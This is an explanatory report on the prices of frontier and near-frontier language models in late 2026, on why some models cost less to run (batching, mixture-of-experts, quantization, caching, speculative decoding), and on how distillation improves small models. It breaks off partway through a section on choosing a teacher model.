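# Near-frontier AI models at low prices: how close they come to the best models and what happens when firms switch

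## Model tiers, prices and the claim of "90 percent as good"

Companies that build language models, which are programs that read and write text, charge by the amount of text a customer sends and receives. Each company usually offers several models at very different prices. In late 2026 OpenAI charges eighty times as much per unit of text for its strongest general model as for its cheapest, and Anthropic's range is just as wide. Frontier models are the most capable models on public sale at a given date. Near-frontier models score somewhat lower on tests, at about the level the best models reached some months earlier. Many of them cost very little, and people who sell or recommend them often describe them as 80 or 90 percent as good as the best. A firm with a large AI bill would gladly give up a tenth of the quality to save nine-tenths of the money, so it matters what that percentage measures.

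### How sellers charge

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and the model then uses to turn one text into another. Current models have billions of parameters, and some have trillions. Models read and write text as tokens, which are fragments of words. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts a token at roughly four characters, or three-quarters of an English word, so an average web page comes to about 2,500 tokens and a long research paper to about 125,000.

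Sellers quote one price for input, the text a customer sends, and a higher one for output, the text the model writes. Output costs five times as much as input for every model in the table below. Most recent models also write reasoning tokens, the working they produce before answering, which sellers bill as output. Google Cloud, for example, has a single output rate for "response and reasoning". Customers can usually set how much effort a model spends on reasoning, and this setting can affect the cost more than the list price does. In *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) asked Anthropic's cheapest model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. The drawing cost about 0.09 cents at the lowest effort and 3.4 cents at the highest, 36 times as much.

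Newcomers are also likely to overlook the price of cached input. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line, and it takes in the whole history of the task again at each step. Sellers keep a processed copy of that history and charge a small fraction of the normal rate to reread it. Willison (2026), in *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”*, reported using 58.7 million tokens on the day in June 2026 when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Of these, 57.6 million were cached reads. He paid about $83, or $1.40 per million tokens, on a model with list prices of $10 for input and $50 for output.

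### Prices in December 2026

The table gives list prices in US dollars per million tokens for prompts of ordinary length. Willison records these prices as they change, and his figures match the sellers' own pages, namely Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and *Claude Haiku 5.5*, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and its listed rates for Terra and Luna, and Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026). The Opus and Sonnet rows come from Anthropic's October price list, except for Sonnet's cached input, whose price Anthropic has since halved (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than 4.5*).

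| Model | Seller | Input | Cached input | Output | Output price relative to the dearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon | Google | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | $3.00 | $0.15 | $15.00 | 38% |
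| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | 25% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | $1.50 | $0.075 | $7.50 | 19% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | OpenAI | $1.00 | $0.05 | $5.00 | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | 1.25% |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | 1.25% |
| Muse Ember | Meta | $0.10 | $0.004 | $0.50 | 1.25% |

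Prices differ eightyfold between the top and bottom rows, but few customers will save quite that much. All three of the cheapest models cost more once a prompt passes a certain length, which is 100,000 tokens for Haiku, 200,000 for Ember and 272,000 for Luna. Haiku's increase is the steepest, to $0.50 for input and $2.50 for output. Its cached rate rises to $0.05, so re-reading a long history on Haiku then costs a quarter of what it costs on Fable 5.2. An agent deep into a long job uses most of its tokens on this re-reading.

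Models also divide text into tokens differently. Willison found that the same long prompt takes about 1.25 times as many tokens on Haiku 5.5 as on its predecessor, which amounts to a price rise that doesn't appear in the price list. Anthropic also charges half the list price for jobs that can wait and double the list price for a faster version of Fable 5.2.

### Price, size and open weights

Cheap models are often neither small, meaning that they have few parameters, nor open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the parameters and run the model. Haiku 5.5 and Luna are among the cheapest models on sale, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes their parameters. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has open weights and is very large, with 2.8 trillion parameters and a download size of 1.56 terabytes. Moonshot charges $3 and $15 for it, more than OpenAI charges for GPT-6.2 Sol,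 and most of the other firms that host it charge the same. Its licence also requires large businesses that resell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. An open-weight model can also be at the frontier. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for which Moonshot promised open weights by early November, scored 55 in October on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules, used to compare models). Only Claude Opus 5.5, with 58, scored higher at the time.

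A model's size is also a poor guide to what it costs to run. Artificial Analysis publishes what it pays to run its whole index on each model, and Willison reproduced the figures in October. Kimi K3 cost $3,658. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B has 27 billion parameters, about a hundredth as many as Kimi K3, but cost $1,336, more than a third as much.

Sellers can also change a price without changing the model. Google doubled the price of Gemini 4 Carbon on December 1, when an introductory offer ended. Meta sold one version of its Muse Spark model at $1.25 and $4.25, or at $0.10 and $0.20 to customers who let Meta use their data to improve its products. In July OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80 percent, to $0.20 and $1.20. The company credited engineering work that had lowered its serving costs by 20 percent, which leaves most of the cut unexplained. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*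 (2026) pointed to pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. Differences in running cost explain part of the spread in the table, but prices are also commercial decisions that sellers can reverse.

### Who says "90 percent as good"

Val Bercovici, chief AI officer at WEKA, said in a Reuters report carried by Inside Retail in the summer of 2026 that open-source models are "90 per cent as good at 10 per cent of the price". The report gives no test or count of tasks to support the 90 per cent figure. WEKA helps companies run AI models faster and more cheaply, so it gains when they decide to run open models themselves.

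The same report names three chief executives who have said that smaller, cheaper models can handle a large share of what companies need: Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Nikesh Arora of Palo Alto Networks and Brian Armstrong of Coinbase. None of them is neutral either. Microsoft sells cheap models of its own, and Arora was publicly urging AI labs to charge now the lower prices they expect to charge in a few years, which is what a large customer would want. They may still be right, since a company that pays for its own models has good reason to find out which ones work, and probably knows more about its own tasks than it could learn from any benchmark.

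In July, Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, argued in *Optimizing the frontier performance curve* (2026) that most tasks do not need a frontier model. He described a small security model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, that Microsoft designed to handle up to 90 percent of the tasks in its security system, while a larger model, GPT-5.4, takes the hardest 10 percent. By Microsoft's account, the combination beat Anthropic's Mythos model by 12 points on a cybersecurity benchmark at half the cost. This is a good result for Microsoft, but it is very different from Bercovici's slogan, because the 90 percent is a target share of tasks, the score belongs to two models working together, and the saving was half.

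The most careful estimate is by the investor Tomasz Tunguz, who used traffic data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models through one account. In the week of August 10, 2026, six models processed about 80 percent of the tokens that OpenRouter attributed to named top models. Tunguz calculated that the six models' average Artificial Analysis score, weighted by traffic, was 77 percent of the best score then available. Their blended price was $0.50 per million tokens, 2.5 percent of Claude Fable 5's $20.

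Tunguz acknowledges the main weakness of the data in a footnote. OpenRouter's rankings leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and a good deal of frontier use probably happens there. So the estimate describes the models that OpenRouter's users prefer, which may not be what the average firm uses. The price comparison is less reliable. The $20 figure is the average of Fable 5's list prices for a customer who sends three input tokens for every output token and uses no caching. The same post cites spending data from the payments company Ramp in which Fable 5 cost about $10 per million tokens, which would put the cheap models at 5 percent of its price. Tunguz also has a stake, since by his own account more of the startups he invests in now default to smaller, fine-tuned or open models. Even so, he says the best model is worth its price for software architecture and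 security design.

### Three claims that sound alike

People who say "90 percent as good" may mean a ratio of test scores, the share of a firm's tasks that the cheap model does equally well, or a lag behind the frontier converted to a percentage. These figures can differ widely for the same model.

Tunguz's 77 percent is a ratio of scores, and such ratios vary widely with the choice of models and tests. Muse Ember's best score on the Intelligence Index in November was 35.8, or 62 percent of the 58 that Opus 5.5 had scored in October, at one-fortieth of the price per token. Kimi K3.1 Pro reached 95 percent of the Opus score at half the price. Neither is close to "90 percent for 10 percent". The choice of test matters just as much. In Anthropic's own comparison, Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 percent on a coding benchmark where Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent, a ratio of 93 percent. On the Remote Labor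 Index, a test of knowledge work, the same two models scored 21.3 and 41.3 percent, a ratio of 52 percent. It is harder to say what such a ratio means, a question that comes up again with the measurement of the gap.

Suleyman's 90 percent is a share of tasks, and it depends on the firm as much as on the model. A company that mostly sorts emails and fills in forms might give nearly all of its work to Haiku 5.5 and notice no difference, even though Haiku scores far below the frontier. A company that designs chips could find that a model with 95 percent of the top score fails at the one task it needs. Leaderboards don't show this share, so a firm has to test the model on its own work and count how many tasks it does well. The firm should also count what the failures cost, since the other 10 percent of tasks may hold most of the value.

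In the Reuters report, Harold Byun, who runs BlueRock, a startup that helps companies run AI systems safely, described the gap in terms of time. He said open-source models used to be more than a year behind the leaders, and now "probably the estimates are they're roughly four months behind." A lag is perhaps the easiest of the three to picture, since a buyer can remember what the best model could do four months ago and ask whether that was enough. But models improve more in four months when progress is fast, so the gap in ability can widen even if the lag stays the same.

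Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic released on October 15, 2025, illustrates two of these claims. The first is about lag. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*, the model coded about as well as Claude Sonnet 4, which had been state of the art five months earlier, at one-third of the cost and more than twice the speed. The second is a ratio of scores. The same announcement quotes a customer, the coding company Augment, whose own test put Haiku 4.5 at 90 percent of the performance of Sonnet 4.5, by then Anthropic's best coding model. Anthropic chose to publish this praise, and neither claim measures what share of its own work a firm could move to the cheaper model. The discount was also modest by today's standards. Willison (2025), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*, noted that the model cost $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, compared with $3 and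 $15 for both Sonnets, and that it was more expensive than the two previous Haiku models.

Anthropic replaced it on October 7, 2026 with Haiku 5.5, at a tenth of the price for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. Anthropic's pitch hardly changed. *Claude Haiku 5.5 is here* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the new model approaches the much more expensive Sonnet 5.5 and beats GPT-6 Luna on Anthropic's published benchmarks. A month later Meta released Muse Ember, which comes within half a point of Haiku's best score on the Intelligence Index at about a third of the cost per task.

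## Why some models cost far less to run

Differences in running costs account for part of the eightyfold spread in prices. Sellers publish little about these costs, but engineers can estimate them fairly closely for models whose designs are public.

### From a request to its cost

Language models mostly run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that fetch and multiply many numbers at once. The GPU handles a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes all the input tokens in parallel and stores intermediate results for each one in the key-value cache (KV cache). In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time. For each new token, it fetches the model's parameters from memory again, along with the KV cache for all earlier tokens, and uses them to compute the result.

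When a model reads its input (prefill), the GPU's arithmetic units stay busy because one fetch of the parameters from memory serves the whole input. When it writes its output (decode), they spend most of their time waiting for memory. In *Inference economics of language models*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) built a theoretical model of these costs and estimated that GPUs use three to five times less of their arithmetic capacity when writing than when reading. That is close to the fivefold difference between input and output prices.

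The cost of output then follows from one division:

> cost per million output tokens = hourly price of the hardware ÷ millions of tokens it writes in an hour

Suppose a machine costs $3 an hour and generates 2,000 tokens a second across all its users. That makes 7.2 million tokens an hour, or about $0.42 per million. A firm charging $0.50 per million would have about $0.08 left. If the machine were idle half the time, each million would cost $0.83 and the firm would lose money.

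### Batching

The biggest influence on tokens per hour is batching, which means working on many customers' requests at once. Erdil gives a formula for the simplest case:

> GPU-seconds per token = the larger of (p × N) ÷ (b × B) and (2 × N) ÷ C

N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, B the memory speed in bytes per second, C the number of arithmetic operations per second, and b the number of requests in the batch. The first term is the time spent fetching parameters, which the whole batch shares. The second is the time spent on arithmetic, which is done separately for each token.

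Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, has 70 billion parameters of two bytes each, so the hardware has to fetch 140 gigabytes for every step. On Erdil's assumptions about Nvidia's H100 chip, rented at $2 an hour, fetching costs about $31 per million tokens with one request and 31 cents with a batch of a hundred. Arithmetic costs about 11 cents regardless of batch size, so batches beyond about 280 requests save nothing more. Erdil's fuller model, which adds the time that chips spend exchanging data, gives a cost of 52 cents with a batch of 127.

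Requests in a batch can share the model's parameters but not the KV cache. According to *SnowballCost* (2026), the cost of reading the cache grows in proportion to L_in × L_out + L_out² ÷ 2, where L_in and L_out are the lengths of the input and output. Batching therefore saves less on very long answers, including those from models that write a lot of reasoning. Long inputs also raise the cost. Erdil calculated that Mistral Large 2, an open-weight model from 2024, reads 36 gigabytes of cache for every token it writes after a 100,000-token prompt. Those reads alone cost about $6 per million output tokens. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta probably add surcharges for long prompts to their cheapest models because of this cost.

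Bigger batches also make each user wait longer for every token, so a seller can cut costs by serving users more slowly. Moonshot offers Kimi K3.1 Pro at two to three times the speed for twice the price, and Anthropic charges half price for jobs that can wait. Batch size can change the energy used per token several-fold on the same model, according to *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), so the cost of running a model depends partly on batch size.

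### Mixture-of-experts designs and quantization

A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes an extreme case in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The main network has 552 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion, under 3 percent, for each output token. Most input tokens skip the upper half of the network and use 8 billion. DeepSeek found that the base model, before its final stages of training, performed about as well as the company's V4-Pro, which has four times as many active parameters, and attributed this partly to better training data. The finished model still trails much larger ones on long tasks that need expert scientific knowledge.

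Activating fewer parameters in a mixture-of-experts model reduces the arithmetic, but it may not reduce the memory traffic. Different tokens need different experts, so a large batch fetches nearly all of them. If one expert in s is active for each token, Erdil's formula gives the share fetched by a batch of b requests as 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b. With one expert in 16 active, a single request fetches 6 percent of the experts, 16 requests fetch 64 percent, and 100 requests fetch practically all. Such a model is cheap to run only when many people use it at the same time, which favours large sellers over a firm that hosts the model for its own staff.

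Quantization means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits, which reduces p in the formula and often speeds up the arithmetic. In Erdil's model, with settings that favour faster replies, Llama 3 70B costs 70 cents per million tokens with 16-bit parameters, 37 cents with 8-bit and 23 cents with 4-bit, while speed for each user rises from 83 to 122 tokens a second. These figures leave out quality. Rounding can make a model's answers worse, and how much depends on which numbers engineers round. DeepSeek stored the main part of its KV cache in about four bits, after training the model to tolerate the rounding, and reported only a marginal loss. It kept another, more sensitive part at eight bits. Two hosts can sell the same open-weight model at different precisions, so the lower price may come with slightly worse answers.

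### Caching and speculative decoding

Sellers keep a processed copy of a long conversation, called its KV cache, so the server processes only the new tokens when the next message arrives. This method is called prefix caching. *Crossflow* (2026) points out that a long conversation can then need less prefill than a short prompt the server has never seen. For the models in the price table, cached input costs between a tenth and a fortieth as much as fresh input. Reusing an exact copy of the cache doesn't change the answers.

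The difficulty is storing all these caches. Mistral Large 2 needs about 360,000 bytes for every token of context. DeepSeek cut the main cache of V4.1-Flash to 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of what the previous Flash model needed. The copies it keeps on disk shrank to an eighth of their previous size, partly because DeepSeek discards some of the cache and rebuilds it approximately, which it says causes a negligible loss of quality. These savings matter most for agents. Sellers have been cutting the price of cached input faster than other prices. Willison noted that when OpenAI moved from GPT-6 Astra to 6.2 Astra in November, the cached price fell from $1.00 to $0.40 per million tokens, while input and output prices fell by a fifth.

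Speculative decoding reduces the number of times the large model has to run. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. It accepts each drafted token with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the probability the large model gives the token and q is the probability the small model gave it. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and supplies its own token. This rule gives the output the same distribution as if the large model had written it alone, so quality does not drop. If the large model accepts 80 percent of drafted tokens, a five-token draft yields about 3.4 tokens per check.

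Speculative decoding mostly increases speed. In Erdil's model, it doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens a second for each user, while the cost per million tokens rises slightly, from $6.54 to $7.33. On a busy machine it can even reduce total output, because every rejected token uses arithmetic that could have served another customer. *ChainFlow* (2026) reports a method that was 1.85 times as fast as ordinary decoding when a small model handled one request at a time, but less than half as fast when it handled 128. *Accelerating PayPal's Commerce Agent with Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports a milder version of this problem. Drafts of three tokens raised the shopping agent's throughput by 22 to 49 percent, whereas drafts of five raised it by 34 percent with one request and only 4 percent with eight or sixteen.

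DeepSeek checks fewer drafted tokens when its machines are busy. *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates how likely each drafted token is to be accepted and decides how many to check based on the current load. On live traffic, V4-Flash users received text 60 to 85 percent faster than with DeepSeek's earlier drafting method, at the same total throughput. In separate tests on a small Qwen model, each check produced an average of 5.1 tokens for code and 3.5 for chat, so more predictable text, such as code, costs less to generate.

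### Older and custom chips

The cost of running a model also depends on the hourly price of the hardware. In 2025 Erdil put the rental price of an H100 at $2.10 an hour, its predecessor the A100 at $1.50, and the older V100 at $0.42. The newer chips do more work per hour, but at the same cost per token, users got only about 25 percent more speed from each generation. Old chips therefore remain useful for models small enough to run well on them.

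Suleyman wrote that Microsoft trained a model for Excel that matches GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks and runs on an A100 or H100. Microsoft reports that its own models have in many cases cut GPU costs by 50 to 90 percent across its products, but these figures combine the savings from smaller models with those from cheaper chips. Suleyman also reported 40 percent better performance per watt on Microsoft's Maia 200 chip, but didn't name the chip it was compared with.

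### Why price is not cost

When many firms sell the same open-weight model, the price tends to stay near the cost. Erdil estimated that hosts of two Llama models in 2024 charged less than twice what the GPUs cost to rent. Anyone could download the parameters and rent the same chips, so a host that charged much more would have lost its customers. A restrictive licence can weaken this competition, which may be why most hosts of Kimi K3 charge the same as Moonshot.

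A company that trains its own models has far more costs to recover than one that hosts somebody else's open-weight model and so has no training costs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Customers or investors have to cover that spending, which is one reason a frontier model's price can be much higher than its running costs would suggest.

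Competition can also change prices while running costs stay the same. In the summer of 2026 the three largest AI companies moved to cut prices within weeks of each other, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle model in its range, by 20 percent in the same round as its 80 percent cut to Luna. Google's introductory offer on Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon temporarily narrowed the price gap between them and the cheaper Hydrogen. Hydrogen cost 25 percent less than either of them on November 30 and 62.5 percent less the next day, although the models had not changed. A firm that compared them in November would have underestimated the saving from the smaller model.

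Michael Watkins, a professor at the business school IMD, thinks this competition mainly affects older capabilities. He argues that once an open-weight model can do something, no seller can charge much for it, but the price of the newest capability starts high again with each generation. In *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up*, Watkins (2026) points out that OpenAI's first frontier reasoning model launched at $60 per million tokens, the same price as GPT-3 in 2021. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra now cost $40 per million output tokens, only a third less.

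### How fast the price of a fixed capability falls

The price of reaching a given test score has fallen much faster. Roodman and Bye (2026) published Epoch AI's latest estimate in September, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They found that the lowest price of reaching each score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. A version of OpenAI's o3 model from January 2025 scored 75 percent on PhD-level science questions at about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents per question.

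The price of a capability falls more slowly as the capability ages, from 66 percent a quarter at first to 32 percent after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium when they first reach a level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down. Nils Lehr objected in a comment on the article that some of the fall may come from investors covering the losses of companies that sell below cost.

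Earlier estimates of how fast prices fall varied more. Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends* found that they fell between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a five- to tenfold fall each year, and credited competition, hardware and better algorithms. All these figures rely on benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* warns that models trained on a stronger model's outputs do disproportionately well on them. If so, the price of real work has fallen more slowly than the price of reaching a given benchmark score.

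*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates a much slower fall in prices, using 21,024 posted prices matched to a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token of the same model fell by only about 7 percent a year. Adjusted for rising quality, prices fell by about 40 percent a year (95 percent interval, 10 to 59 percent). Epoch's 13-fold fall is equivalent to 92 percent a year.

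The two estimates probably differ so much because they describe different buyers. Epoch follows the cheapest model that reaches a given score, which is the price for a customer who switches whenever something cheaper comes along. Zhu's index covers a broader range of the models on sale. Zhu's estimate is also fragile. When Zhu left out six reference points that models might have seen in training, two versions of the estimate fell by 0.40 to 0.51 log points a year, about as much as the entire main estimate, although the ranking of the models barely changed. Zhu also could not establish that the quality-adjusted price per completed task had fallen at all.

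## How distillation and task-specific training improve small models

Developers make small models more capable through distillation, which trains one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher), and through intensive training on a single kind of task. Forms of distillation differ in how much access to the teacher they require, which largely determines which developers can use them.

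### Matching the teacher's probabilities

At each position in a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Ordinary training raises the probability of the token that came next and treats every other token as equally wrong. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean instead trained a small network on all of a large network's probabilities, because the probabilities of wrong answers also contain information. In their example, a good image classifier will rarely mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is far less likely still to mistake it for a carrot.

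A well-trained teacher is usually so confident that the probabilities of its wrong answers are tiny and barely affect the student. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided every logit by a number called the temperature, T, before computing the probabilities:

> probability of token i = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ ÷ T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum covers every token. A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary probabilities, and a higher one spreads them out. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and there are only three possible next words:

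| Next word | Teacher's logit | Teacher at T = 1 | Teacher at T = 2 | Student's logit | Student at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 6 | 87.9% | 70.5% | 3 | 45.0% |
| Sydney | 4 | 11.9% | 25.9% | 3 | 45.0% |
| Paris | 0 | 0.2% | 3.5% | 0 | 10.0% |

Training moves each of the student's logits in proportion to the gap between the two T = 2 columns, divided by T. Canberra's logit rises by 0.128 units, Sydney's falls by 0.095 and Paris's by 0.033. Training on the correct answer alone would keep pushing the probabilities of Sydney and Paris towards zero. Training on the teacher's probabilities instead teaches the student that Sydney is a much more plausible mistake than Paris.

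When the correct answer is also known, Hinton and colleagues combined both targets:

> loss = λ × T² × H(teacher, student at T) + (1 − λ) × H(correct answer, student at T = 1)

H is the cross-entropy, which is the sum of each target probability times the logarithm of the student's corresponding probability, with the sign changed. In the example, the first H is 0.85, and its minimum is 0.71, when the student matches the teacher exactly. The factor T² makes up for the teacher's signal weakening as the temperature rises. The weight λ sets the balance between the teacher and the correct answer, and the best results came from giving the correct answer considerably less weight.

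"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested distillation on recognising handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained normally made 146. The same small network made 74 when it also learned from the large one's probabilities. In another run, the researchers removed every 3 from the small network's training images. It could learn what a 3 looks like only from the probabilities the large network assigned to images of other digits. After they adjusted one number, its bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test.

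For a language model, developers apply the same loss at every token. They need the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, often about 100,000 tokens, and normally a student that divides text into tokens the same way. Only the teacher's owner, or someone running an open-weight teacher, can get all those probabilities.

### Training on the teacher's written answers

Any customer can collect the text that a closed model writes. A developer sends this teacher model a large set of prompts, saves the answers and trains a smaller student model to reproduce them token by token. Each answer is a sample from the teacher's probabilities, so with enough text the student approaches those probabilities, though more slowly than if it trained on them directly.

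This method became popular in 2023, when several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's outputs. Vicuna's developers claimed it had 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality, and sellers make similar claims today. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. In blind comparisons on 255 prompts, about 70 crowd workers rated roughly 70 percent of the imitation models' outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

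But on scored tests of general knowledge, factual questions and coding, the imitation models did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes worse, however much imitation data they were trained on. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and the crowd workers often missed their factual errors. Imitating one narrow skill worked much better. When Gudibande and colleagues trained a model on about 6,000 factual questions and answers generated by ChatGPT, it quickly approached ChatGPT's accuracy on that kind of question. They concluded that developers of open models should focus on building better base models.

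In 2025 DeepSeek trained small Llama and Qwen models on about 800,000 outputs from its reasoning model R1, some 600,000 of which included step-by-step working. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (Wani, Page and colleagues, February 2026) compared these distilled models with the models they came from. The team, based at Lenovo, ran the six small and mid-sized models itself and took the teachers' scores from published reports. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition.

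| Model | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.4% | 10.0% |
| The same size, distilled from R1 | 49.0% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7% | 22.5% |
| The same size, distilled from R1 | 65.2% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.0% | 76.0% |
| The same size, distilled from R1-0528 | 61.1% | 86.0% |
| R1 (teacher) | 71.5% | 79.8% |
| R1-0528 (teacher) | 81.0% | 91.4% |

The Llama results partly answer the 2023 criticism. Copying a teacher's style can't raise a score in competition mathematics from 10 to 50 percent, so the students had learned to solve problems they could not solve before. The distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama beat the ordinary 70-billion one on both tests. But the tests were in mathematics and science, the subjects reasoning data covers best, and Gudibande and colleagues had already found that imitation works where the data is dense. The students also scored well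 below their teachers, with the 8B Llama student reaching 69 percent of R1's score in science and 63 percent in mathematics.

The Qwen pair is harder to interpret. Distillation added ten points in mathematics but slightly lowered the science score. Wani and colleagues call Qwen3 8B "vanilla", meaning not distilled, but according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), Alibaba had trained the small Qwen3 models with a bigger Qwen model as teacher. The comparison is therefore probably between a model distilled once and one distilled twice. A model that already reasons well may gain less from copying a teacher, especially on questions that depend on knowledge.

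Wani and colleagues also estimated that creating a distilled 8B model takes over 2,000 times less computation than training an ordinary one. They calculated ordinary training as 6 × parameters × tokens, which is about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations for Qwen3 8B and its 36 trillion tokens. Distillation needed about 8.5 × 10²⁰, almost all of it to run the 685-billion-parameter teacher. But this leaves out the student's original training. The student was a Qwen model that Alibaba had already trained with the larger amount of computation, so distillation added about 0.05 percent to the total and replaced none of it. Wani and colleagues also had to guess the length of the teacher's answers, at 750 tokens each, and longer reasoning would take more computation.

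### Grading what the student writes

A student that only copies may also go further wrong with every step once it makes a mistake the teacher would never make, because its training text did not cover that situation. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, cite a theoretical result from before language models that, in the worst case, the total error from small copying mistakes grows with the square of the length of the task. This can matter a great deal for long answers.

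On-policy distillation deals with this by letting the student write and the teacher grade. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares copying to watching a chess grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions that a beginner gets into. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that pass a check, is more like playing alone and learning only who won. In on-policy distillation a coach comments on each of the beginner's own moves. The comment is a number for every token:

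> reward = log(teacher's probability of the token) − log(student's probability of the token)

At ordinary temperature, the student in the Australian example gives Canberra and Sydney 49 percent each. Its reward is log(0.119 ÷ 0.488), or about −1.4, for writing "Sydney" and about +0.6 for writing "Canberra". Thinking Machines Lab describes a real case in which a small Qwen model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. The teacher's probabilities penalised the words that started the wrong line of thought, but not the wrong final answer, because it followed from everything before it.

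This detailed feedback saves a lot of computation. Alibaba's Qwen team tried two methods on a model that had learned from teacher text and scored 55.0 percent on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 percent with 17,920 GPU-hours, and on-policy distillation raised the same model's score to 74.4 percent with 1,800. Thinking Machines Lab then took another Qwen model from 60 to 70 percent and estimated that this needed 9 to 30 times less computation than training on more teacher text. The estimate could be too high or too low, because nobody ran the alternative and the lab extrapolated that about 2 million prompts would have been enough.

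| Method | What the developer needs from the teacher | Who can usually get it |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary | The teacher's owner, or anyone running an open-weight teacher |
| Training on written answers | Text, preferably with the reasoning | Any customer, within the seller's terms |
| On-policy distillation | The probability of each token the student wrote | The teacher's owner, or anyone running an open-weight teacher |

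Song and Zheng also describe substitutes for developers who see only the teacher's text. One method trains a separate model to tell the teacher's answers from the student's and rewards the student when its answers pass for the teacher's. Another compares the two sets of answers, lists what the better ones have in common and grades the student against that list. Both methods score whole answers, not individual tokens.

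Many developers now use on-policy distillation without a larger teacher. Skills that a model gains in one stage of reinforcement learning tend to fade during the next, so DeepSeek trained separate experts for different domains, such as mathematics or code, and then distilled them into a single V4 model. According to Hugging Face's article, such teachers are usually the same size as the student, and NVIDIA used more than ten of them for Nemotron 3 Ultra. The coding company Cursor used the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher had a hint in its prompt, and the student learned to behave as if it had seen the hint.

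### Choosing a teacher

The strongest teacher doesn't always produce the best student. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, mostly at Apple, on up to 512 billion tokens. They fitted a formula that can be written, slightly simplified, as:

> L_S = L_T + g × (A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β)^γ

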